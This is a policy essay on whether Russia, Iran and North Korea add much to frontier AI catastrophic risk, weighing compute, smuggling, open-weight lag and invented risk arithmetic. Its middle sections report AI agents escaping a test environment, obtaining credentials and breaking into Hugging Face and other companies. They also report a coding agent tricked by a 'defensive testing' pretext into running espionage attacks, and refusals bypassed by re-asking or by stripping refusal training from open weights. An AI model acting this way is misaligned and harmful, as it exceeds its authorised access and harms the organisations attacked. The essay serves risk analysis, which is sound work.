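# How much revisionist states matter to frontier AI risk

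## What the question asks, and where Russia, Iran and North Korea stand in AI

A revisionist state is one that wants to change the international order by pressure or force. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term usually means Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies in the United States and China build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. None of the three revisionist states does, but all three have experienced hacking forces, and Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much such states add to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some think that a state so far behind can do little that others would not do sooner and on a larger scale. Others reply that a state needs far less capability to cause a disaster than to build a frontier model.

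### Which states, and why not China

"Revisionist" is a term from international relations, where its opposite is "status quo" power. Scholars dispute the label, with some reason. It treats the existing order as the baseline, so a government that likes the order will tend to find revisionists only among its opponents. Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang all describe their own conduct as defence against American pressure. The order's defenders also use force. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before, including one between Iran and Israel and the United States, and another in which Russia and North Korea fought Ukraine. The term is still useful if it refers only to a method (pressure or force) and doesn't imply who is in the right. "Rogue state", a political label for governments that supposedly defy international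 rules, carries more of a judgement about who is in the right.

For AI, the most important difference among the four countries is that China develops frontier systems, while Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on other countries for them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on which countries can secure access to frontier AI, distinguishes "producer" states, in practice the United States and China, from "dependent" states. It puts the two producers' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. Many analysts nonetheless group China with the other three. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, a survey of state-linked hacking groups by the security company Trend Micro, borrows the phrase "axis of upheaval" for all four. That grouping may suit a survey of hacking, but China's AI risks are mostly those of a developer and call for remedies suited to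 developers. Dependent states are limited to what the producers sell, publish or fail to guard, so China is relevant to the other three chiefly as their supplier.

### Training, running and access

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the outputs are good enough. To run a model, someone loads the finished weights onto chips and gives it work. Training at the frontier is the expensive part, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying there grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Running a model takes much less compute (the processing power that chips supply), at least for a modest number of users. A finished model can also be fine-tuned, which means training it a little further on new data, and a small cluster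 of chips is often enough for that.

"Behind in AI" can mean unable to train a frontier model or unable to use one. A state that could never train such a model might still run one if it can obtain the weights, or use one through someone else's service. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, so it can monitor users and cut them off. Governments can also restrict access. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly distinguish foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone.

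Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Running it takes a rack of modern AI chips, because the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. Smaller open models run on an ordinary desktop computer.

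A catastrophe, in this context, means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It could come about through:

- misuse, where somebody deliberately employs AI to do the harm, for instance to help make a pathogen;
- war, where AI makes a conflict between armed states more likely or more destructive;
- loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop.

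A small early example of loss of control came in July 2026, when models that the American developer OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got out of a supposedly isolated environment and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the press's description of models "gone rogue". They blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. If they are right, loss of control depends partly on containment, and anyone who carelessly operates a sufficiently capable model risks it, whether or not they trained it.

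### Two senses of "matter"

The claim that North Korea matters to AI risk might be about what share of the ways an AI catastrophe could happen involve North Korea. Or it might be about how much the risk would fall if governments spent effort on North Korea in particular.

A state might account for a large part of the danger while outsiders have almost no means of changing its behaviour, which is roughly how many people see Russia's nuclear forces. Or it might account for a small part that outsiders could easily remove. The policy that changes a state's prospects may also need to target someone other than that state. If North Korean hackers run whatever open models they can download, the companies that publish the weights make the decisions that affect them.

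### Added risk

Both senses need a measure of what a state contributes. Added risk is the risk of catastrophe with a given state's actions, less the risk that would remain without them. For any one pathway a simple calculation gives a first estimate:

**added risk = (chance of getting the capability × chance of using it or losing hold of it × chance that catastrophe follows) − risk that others would have caused anyway**

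Each probability in brackets assumes the previous step has happened. "Losing hold" covers accidents, leaks and AI systems that escape control, so it can happen without the state intending harm.

This example estimates the risk that a state adds over ten years through one pathway, a biological attack with the help of an open-weight model. **All of the numbers are invented.** Suppose the state has a 50% chance of obtaining a model good enough to help. If it does, there is a 4% chance that it uses the model for an attack or lets it reach someone who does. If that happens, there is a 5% chance of mass death. The product is 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000. Now suppose that in four out of ten of those cases, another group with the same downloaded model would have caused a comparable disaster anyway. Subtracting those cases leaves an added risk of 6 in 10,000. If the risk of AI catastrophe from all sources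 were 5%, this pathway would account for a little over 1% of it.

The policy question is different, as the same invented numbers show. A measure that halved the state's chance of getting the model would cut the added risk from 6 to 3 in 10,000. A measure that cut the total risk by just one-fiftieth, say through better practice at the leading developers, would remove 10 in 10,000. On those figures, the measure aimed at developers should come first unless the one aimed at the state costs less than about a third as much.

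Nobody knows the true values, and the calculation is mostly useful for locating disagreements. Being behind in AI directly lowers only a state's chance of getting the capability, not the chance that its government will use what it has. The size of that reduction depends on the lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in a model the state can use. Some pathways need no frontier AI. For example, a state that connects a mediocre model to its existing nuclear arsenal already has the dangerous part, the weapons. The subtraction also varies widely, from large for anything that thousands of people could download to close to zero for a Russian nuclear launch, which only Russia can order.

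Pathways overlap, so adding up their results will overstate the total somewhat. A state can also raise the risk that others create, for example by frightening a leading developer's government into rushing. This counts toward the state's added risk, though it fits the formula less neatly.

### Russia

Russia is the strongest of the three in AI, but it cannot make advanced chips. A Taiwanese manufacturer produced its two domestic processor lines, Elbrus and Baikal, and deliveries stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that more than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors were stranded in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, Russia's most advanced chipmaking targets 65 nanometres, a process that leading manufacturers introduced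 about twenty years ago.

Sberbank, the country's largest lender and the main force behind its AI push, relies on stockpiled Western chips, Chinese chips and some domestic ones. Reuters reported that its chief executive, German Gref, said during President Putin's visit to China in May 2026 that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's flagship model. He may not get enough of them. www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) notes that Huawei plans to release 750,000 processors this year, though the yield of usable ones is low, and that China's own internet giants are competing for them. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth of chips earlier in the year.

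Russia has models under its own brands, but at least some are built on Chinese ones. Sberbank launched GigaChat Ultra in March 2026, and the search company Yandex has its own model family. T-Bank, a large private bank, openly builds its models on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program adds that the Sberbank and Yandex models are reportedly Chinese models with further training, and that Russian companies can fine-tune models but cannot train them from scratch. The claim about Sberbank and Yandex is second-hand, and the claim that Russian companies cannot train from scratch is probably too sweeping for a bank with a stock of Western chips. It is much safer to say that Russia cannot train models at frontier scale.

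Russia's other means of doing harm are first-rate. The military intelligence service (GRU), the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and the domestic security service (FSB) all have experienced hacking units. Russia also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces*, SIPRI's annual count (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), puts its military stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads in January 2026. In March, the head of US Strategic Command put it at about 4,600. Nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert belong to Russia and the United States. New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and outsiders lost the official data it had provided.

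### North Korea

North Korea's known AI hardware is old. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state-run think tank, lists three products that the North uses for AI: Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre card from 2016; Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone chip from about 2016. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) relays the list. A P100 has at most 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take nearly ninety of them just to hold the compressed weights of Kimi K3. However, the list includes only what South Korean analysts have detected, and the South Korean think tank also says that the North obtains export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reported such imports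 in January.

North Korea cannot meet its need for advanced chips through domestic production. South Korean authorities know of only three working semiconductor plants in the North, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). Russia, the most likely partner, has no advanced chips to spare.

North Korea has done AI research since at least the 1990s, and in 2024 South Korean intelligence experts saw signs that it was exploring a generative model of its own. There is clear evidence that it runs models built by others. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, free or cheap programs that run AI models on a local machine. Irish Examiner's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* gives a likely reason, which is that the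 operators can process documents without sending anything sensitive to an outside service. No developer can monitor or stop such use. This fits 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), which describes a regime that prefers easier options over original development. The regime does invest in people, though, and is reportedly setting up AI research units such as Research Center 227, under its main intelligence agency, near the universities that train its hackers.

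Those hackers also brought North Korea about $2 billion from cryptocurrency theft in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure, according to sanctions monitors cited by the Institute for the Study of War. With that income, North Korea probably has more trouble finding a seller of advanced chips and getting them across the border than paying for them, although missiles and fuel compete for the same money. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the country had around 60 assembled nuclear warheads in January 2026 and enough fissile material for at least 90.

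### Iran

Iran is the hardest of the three to assess. The fullest recent account is *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), from Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence. It reports that Iran's former supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered a national AI strategy in 2021 to reduce dependence on foreigners, but that sanctions and isolation have severely held the country back. The advances that outsiders can see, it says, appear to come from partners: Russian military AI and drone technology, and surveillance systems from Russia and China. The report also warns that Iran's internet blackouts leave large gaps in what outsiders can observe. The lack of public evidence for a strong Iranian model or a large stock of chips is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a more open country.

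Iranian hackers' use of American AI is better documented. Groups with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security have used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both are closed models from the United States, which, together with Israel, began airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Hostile states can evidently still use closed models, but the developers can see the activity and report it, which is how much of this came to light. Recorded Future judges that AI very likely sped up Iran's existing hacking, propaganda and repression, and did not give it new abilities. Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield.

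Iran has no known nuclear weapons despite its enrichment programme, and Kristensen and Korda do not count it among the nine nuclear-armed states. An AI failure in its nuclear command is therefore not a present danger. An AI failure in its conventional forces could be, because low-level conflict continued into the summer of 2026 and Recorded Future expects Tehran to prioritise rebuilding its missiles, drones and naval forces.

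## The argument that states far behind in AI add little to catastrophic risk

Russia, Iran and North Korea all depend on chips and models from elsewhere. The case for giving them little weight in AI risk starts from that dependence:

1. The most dangerous AI capabilities appear first in frontier models.
2. Frontier models need an amount of compute that the United States and China almost wholly control.
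3. States under sanctions cannot assemble that much compute.
4. By the time such a state gets a dangerous capability, others have had it for months and can prepare.
5. So attention belongs on the leading developers.

No single source makes this whole argument. It combines claims from an AI company, universities and think tanks, and some of the people who made those claims would reject the conclusion. In the added-risk formula, premises 1 to 3 imply a lower chance that a state gets a dangerous capability. Premise 4 implies a lower chance that catastrophe follows, and also a larger risk to subtract, because others had the capability first and might have caused the same disaster.

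### Whether dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for premise 1 in *AI and International Security*, which OpenAI published. They observe that the first developers to reach important thresholds have been those that used enormous computing resources, although better algorithms have also brought fast progress. They add that a model's abilities in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks tend to improve together. If that continues, whoever crosses one threshold first will cross many of them first.

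OpenAI is among the largest users of compute and gains from the belief that compute decides who leads, so outside evidence should count for more. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies provided some in July 2026, when they assessed Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41. This gap is what premise 1 predicts, but it comes from one benchmark, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so it compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

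The premise is weaker for specialised systems. Pruet and colleagues exclude narrow applications from their paper and discuss the possibility of "spiky" AI, which would have extraordinary ability in only a few areas. With such a system, a developer could lead in one dangerous field without leading in AI overall, and might need much less compute to do so.

### How much compute a frontier model takes

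The usual unit for comparing stocks of AI chips is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that 40% of this speed goes into useful work. Then one chip performs, in one day:

**10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations**

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is five times the threshold above which a short-lived American rule of January 2025 put the weights of closed models under export control. It needs about 14.5 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips working for 145 days. Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of that size the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, and estimate its capital cost at three to five billion dollars and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts.

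Training an older model takes far less chip time. By the same arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, would take about 580,000 chip-days, or 58 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski take their figure of about 90% for the American and Chinese share of frontier compute from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index relies on one set of measurements by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In May 2025, Epoch estimated that the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common type of AI chip.) The 90% figure is therefore a single estimate, now over a year old, and the works that cite it don't independently confirm it.

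It also describes where machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives nearly the same shares, cautions that location determines neither ownership nor access, since some machines have foreign owners and many are open to cloud customers. Ownership looks more lopsided, with five American companies owning over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of around 20 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave an earlier count of over 15 million in January 2026.

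Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* gives two higher estimates: about 2.7 million, based on shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud access, and about 2.8 million, based on the workloads that China's AI industry runs.

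The figure for Russia is much smaller and less reliable. www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) reports that Russian data centres had about 10,000 graphics processors in March 2025. It cites a vice president of Rostelecom, the national telecoms company, who says the market needs 70,000 by 2030. Rostelecom runs data centres, so it has reason to describe a shortage. The article does not break down the count by type of chip, and the count may also miss military or secret machines.

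| Holder | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | Time for a GPT-4-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million | 3 days | 3 hours |
| China, range of estimates | 1 to 2.8 million | 5 to 14 days | 5 to 14 hours |
| Russian data centres, March 2025 | 10,000, if all were H100s | 4 years | 58 days |
| Iran | no reliable count | – | – |
| North Korea | no reliable count | – | – |

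The times are calculated as if each holder used all its chips on a single run, which nobody would attempt, so they only show relative scale. The Russian row is probably too favourable. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the most widely used card among a sample of Russian companies is Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card much slower than an H100.

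The public evidence on North Korea consists of product names and reports of smuggling. The best data-centre card on the South Korean list, the P100, is roughly a fiftieth as fast as an H100. Ten thousand P100s would take about eight years to complete a GPT-4-scale training run, and nobody has shown that North Korea has close to that many. As far as outsiders know, Iran could have a few hundred chips or several thousand.

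Premise 2 looks right even if the estimates are far off. Russia's known stock is about 0.05% of the world's, so even if the true figure were twenty times higher, its share would be only about 1%. Many Russians would agree. In the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol*, a Russian expert describes an American and Chinese duopoly in generative AI that will most likely last, because catching up takes more investment than most countries can afford. He calls Russia only a secondary AI power.

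### Whether sanctioned states could assemble the chips

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state outside the two producers is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability, not even rich countries with full access to American chips. A country under sanctions has a harder task. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) thinks Russia has more fundamental problems than sanctions: weak property rights, a lack of independent courts and a political system that protects old elites. He points out that the most successful technology companies with Russian founders now operate abroad, including Nebius, which sells AI computing power to Microsoft. In Iran, sanctions helped create a domestic technology boom in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized the successful companies.

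If Kiselev is right, premise 3 would still hold if sanctions ended. But his general rule, that regimes run by a small circle inevitably stagnate technologically, fits badly with China, a one-party state that builds frontier models. The rule is also about commercial innovation and may not apply to state programmes. North Korea, which has neither property rights nor independent courts, built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions by concentrating resources on a single state programme.

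The larger weakness in premise 3 is chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. If a tenth of those 660,000 had gone on to Russia, they could have completed the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in a little over seven months. There is no evidence of any such transfer, and Chinese companies want the chips for themselves, but the route exists. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of Russia's imported GPUs and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% a few years later.

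Smaller components reach sanctioned countries even more easily. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined 705 AI-relevant parts in Russia's drone supply. American firms accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, despite years of sanctions. A frontier cluster is much harder to buy through front companies, and harder to hide, because it needs 100,000 large processors with fast links between them, plus power and cooling, while a drone needs only one small processor.

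A modest cluster of about 1,600 H100s could complete a GPT-4-scale training run in a year. At the cost per chip that Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply, it would cost $50 million to $80 million before any black-market premium. North Korea's reported cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 would have paid for it many times over. So premise 3 is fairly safe for training a model at the 2026 frontier, but much less so for one at the 2023 frontier.

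Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs to Build Top* describes a larger Russian plan to build up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. If all ten were built, they would together hold at least the 100,000 chips in the calculation above. But the plan depends on chips that Russia cannot legally buy, and the frontier will have advanced by 2030. If training costs double every year, the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's growth range, training at the frontier would cost sixteen times as much in 2030 as in 2026.

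Progress in algorithms helps states that are behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and they conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. That seems too optimistic for Russia, given its known stock of chips. After one year, the training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 5 million chip-days, still well over a year's work for 10,000 H100s. After two years it would need 1.8 million, or about six months' work. Russia would then match a capability about two and a half years after it first appeared, assuming it had the engineers and put every chip it owned into one run.

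### Whether others could prepare in time

Premise 4 requires both a delay and defenders who are able to use it. No author discussed here makes quite this claim. Pruet and colleagues come closest, writing that a nation which believes it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption will be less tempted to strike first. But they are describing a government that fears its rival's lead, which is in a different position from a hospital or a water company waiting for capabilities to reach hostile hackers.

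The delay clearly helps defenders in computer security. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in the widely used SQLite database. Only attackers knew of the flaw, and developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite this as an example of defenders using the same abilities as attackers. They also warn that frontier systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and that poorly funded bodies with old systems will gain least. A two-year delay might do nothing for an organisation still running unsupported software after five years, though even a short delay would help a company that patches within days.

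The length of the delay depends on how a state gets the capability. A state that has to train its own model may wait years, while one that downloads an open model gets whatever level of capability the publisher has reached. In the July 2026 tests, the open model Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

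Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than software attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argues that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight. Vaccines and stockpiles take far longer, and governments have to decide to pay for them before anyone has seen the threat. If that is right, the argument that states far behind in AI add little risk is weakest for biological weapons, because it assumes that people will use their warning time well.

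### Where control failed in 2026

The views of people who worry most about loss of control support focusing on the leading developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team expects loss of control by default if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every strategically relevant activity, in the near term. If the danger comes from building such a system, the developers closest to building one deserve the most scrutiny. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly warns that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state.

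Break-ins to real computer systems by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in 2026 support the same conclusion. In the best-known case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability. In early August, Meta said that its AI had also hacked another company. Agents from Anthropic and Google have broken into real systems too. These four leading developers have far more money and security expertise than most organisations that will ever run an AI agent.

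OpenAI's models had instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the operators had not reliably enforced any boundary. On this reading, control failed inside the developer before the question of public release arose, whereas much regulation focuses on the terms of release. That supports premise 5. However, containment can fail wherever someone runs a capable model, so a Russian ministry or a North Korean hacking unit could make OpenAI's mistake with a downloaded model.

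Outsiders cannot tell from the record whether this has already happened. Companies in the United States face pressure to disclose incidents because victims can complain and journalists ask questions, and some companies want to be seen as candid. They may also have a commercial motive, since Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings about dangerous models double as publicity. Russia, Iran and North Korea disclose no such incidents, but outsiders would see the same silence if a good deal had gone wrong.

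The number of chips a country has also affects how many break-ins to expect. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents had produced four break-ins, one for each of the four companies, and break-ins occurred in proportion to chips, Russia's 10,000 would have produced 0.002 of a break-in. Even if Russian operators were a hundred times as careless, the chance of a single case would be only about one in five. The lack of known Russian cases is therefore almost no evidence of how careful Russian operators are. It is compatible with the argument's central idea that states with little compute have few chances to lose control of AI, but those chances could grow quickly as powerful models become cheaper to run.

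### Which premise each objection attacks

Some of the researchers cited for the argument object to its conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the material that let governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which fits premises 2 and 3 well. But they conclude that governments should work to keep chips away from "rogue actors", including terrorist groups and "small pariah states". The two positions can be reconciled, since sanctioned states lack chips partly because other governments work to deny them chips. If those governments stopped because of premise 5, premise 3 might no longer be true. The argument is safer as a claim about where additional effort should go than as a reason to drop existing controls.

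The most serious objections are that a state can contribute to a catastrophe with old or borrowed AI, or with no AI of its own. If so, the compute arithmetic and premises 2 and 3 can all be entirely correct and still be of little use for judging the danger.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| A government could put a mediocre model into the chain of decisions that leads to a nuclear launch. | 1: the danger comes from the weapons and needs no frontier capability. |
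| A weak state could use AI-made deception to push two stronger states into war. | 1: the deception may need only ordinary models. |
| Smugglers could supply a large cluster, or China could. | 3: the barrier depends on enforcement and on Chinese choices. |
| A state could download, rent or steal a model that it could never train. | 4: the delay may shrink to months or, with theft, to almost nothing. |
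| Defenders may lack the money or the time to use their warning. | 4: a delay does not guarantee preparation. |
| A state that is behind may deploy AI carelessly in order to catch up. | 5: safer practice at leading developers would not reach its operators. |
| A state could attack or threaten other countries' AI projects. | 5: an outsider could raise the risk at the leading developers themselves. |
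| More states able to do frontier work would make a pause harder to coordinate, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team argues. | 5: a holdout could matter more than its own models would suggest. |

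## How fast advanced capabilities reach states that cannot build them

On the estimates above, Russia could train its own equivalent of a frontier model about two and a half years after the leaders, if it put every AI chip that outsiders know of into the job. It doesn't have to wait that long. A state can download an open-weight model, or use a closed one through its developer's service, if necessary under a false name. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a state that insists on building its own model will find each past level of capability easier to reach. (Theft and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, are further options.)

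### Renting and downloading

Anyone who gets past the developer's checks can use the same hosted model as every other customer on the day it goes on sale. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

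Developers can monitor attackers who use their hosted models and cut off their access. Open-weight models arrive later, but developers lose that control once the weights are released. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that survives release. But people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got round this by asking again a few times.

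Licences are unlikely to keep open-weight models from these states either. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, in the *Data Points* newsletter, reports that Moonshot's licence puts commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service. A North Korean hacking group is unlikely to be deterred by these terms.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how falling training costs affect leaders and laggards. In slightly simplified notation:

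**p = A(H(i))**

Here *i* is the money an actor spends on training compute. *H* converts the money into computing operations, and improves as chips get cheaper for a given speed. *A* converts the operations into performance (p), and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Both improvements have two consequences:

- the access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it;
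- the performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, and this applies to the leaders' budgets too.

The paper's figures for image recognition show how quickly the access effect can work. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Over four years, these rates together would cut the cost of a training run by a factor of roughly 160 (40 from algorithms and 4 from chips), from $1,000 to about $6. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

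Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain threshold. The biggest spenders reach it first, then actors with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By the time moderate spenders reach it, the leaders have advanced further and may have found another dangerous capability. Laggards therefore keep acquiring new capabilities without catching up. This supports the claims that leading developers encounter new dangers first and that those dangers later spread to others.

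Leaders have pulled further ahead in training than the basic model implies. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the top developers have largely stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

Two things help states with few chips catch up. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and once models reach it, better ones are no more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and anyone can match that now. Some specialised models also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 operations to train. At the speed assumed in the previous section, one H100 would finish that in three days. Biological design tools like this could matter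 for weapons. The shortage of chips in Russia, Iran or North Korea would barely slow the development of such tools, though a shortage of biologists and data might.

The basic model also assumes that actors can use only the AI systems they train themselves. The paper later drops this assumption, because when a developer publishes its weights, others can use the system without paying to train it. How far open models lag behind the frontier then matters much more for a sanctioned state than its own budget.

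### How far open models lag

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months.

The "not significantly better" test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

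*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, where developers can't easily train on the questions. The private results may exaggerate the lag somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the original.

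AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer Epoch AI estimate for the successor model, GLM-5.3.

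It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has narrowed. Epoch's general figure has risen slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. The LessWrong analysis finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. These studies measure different things, but their recent results all fall between 4 and 10 months.

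All of these estimates also measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. Today's closed models could stay ahead for a longer or shorter time. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the most closely examined case so far. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly with AISI and published the results on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights (CAISI, 2026).

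Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks on ExploitBench, the browser test described earlier. The test also gives credit for stages short of that, such as reproducing a crash or reading and writing memory that should be off limits. With those stages counted, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

The other test used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the attacker's goal. The table shows how far each model got with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

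| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7, for the two best |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But a low rate is less of an obstacle when an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so ten runs would cost about $460.

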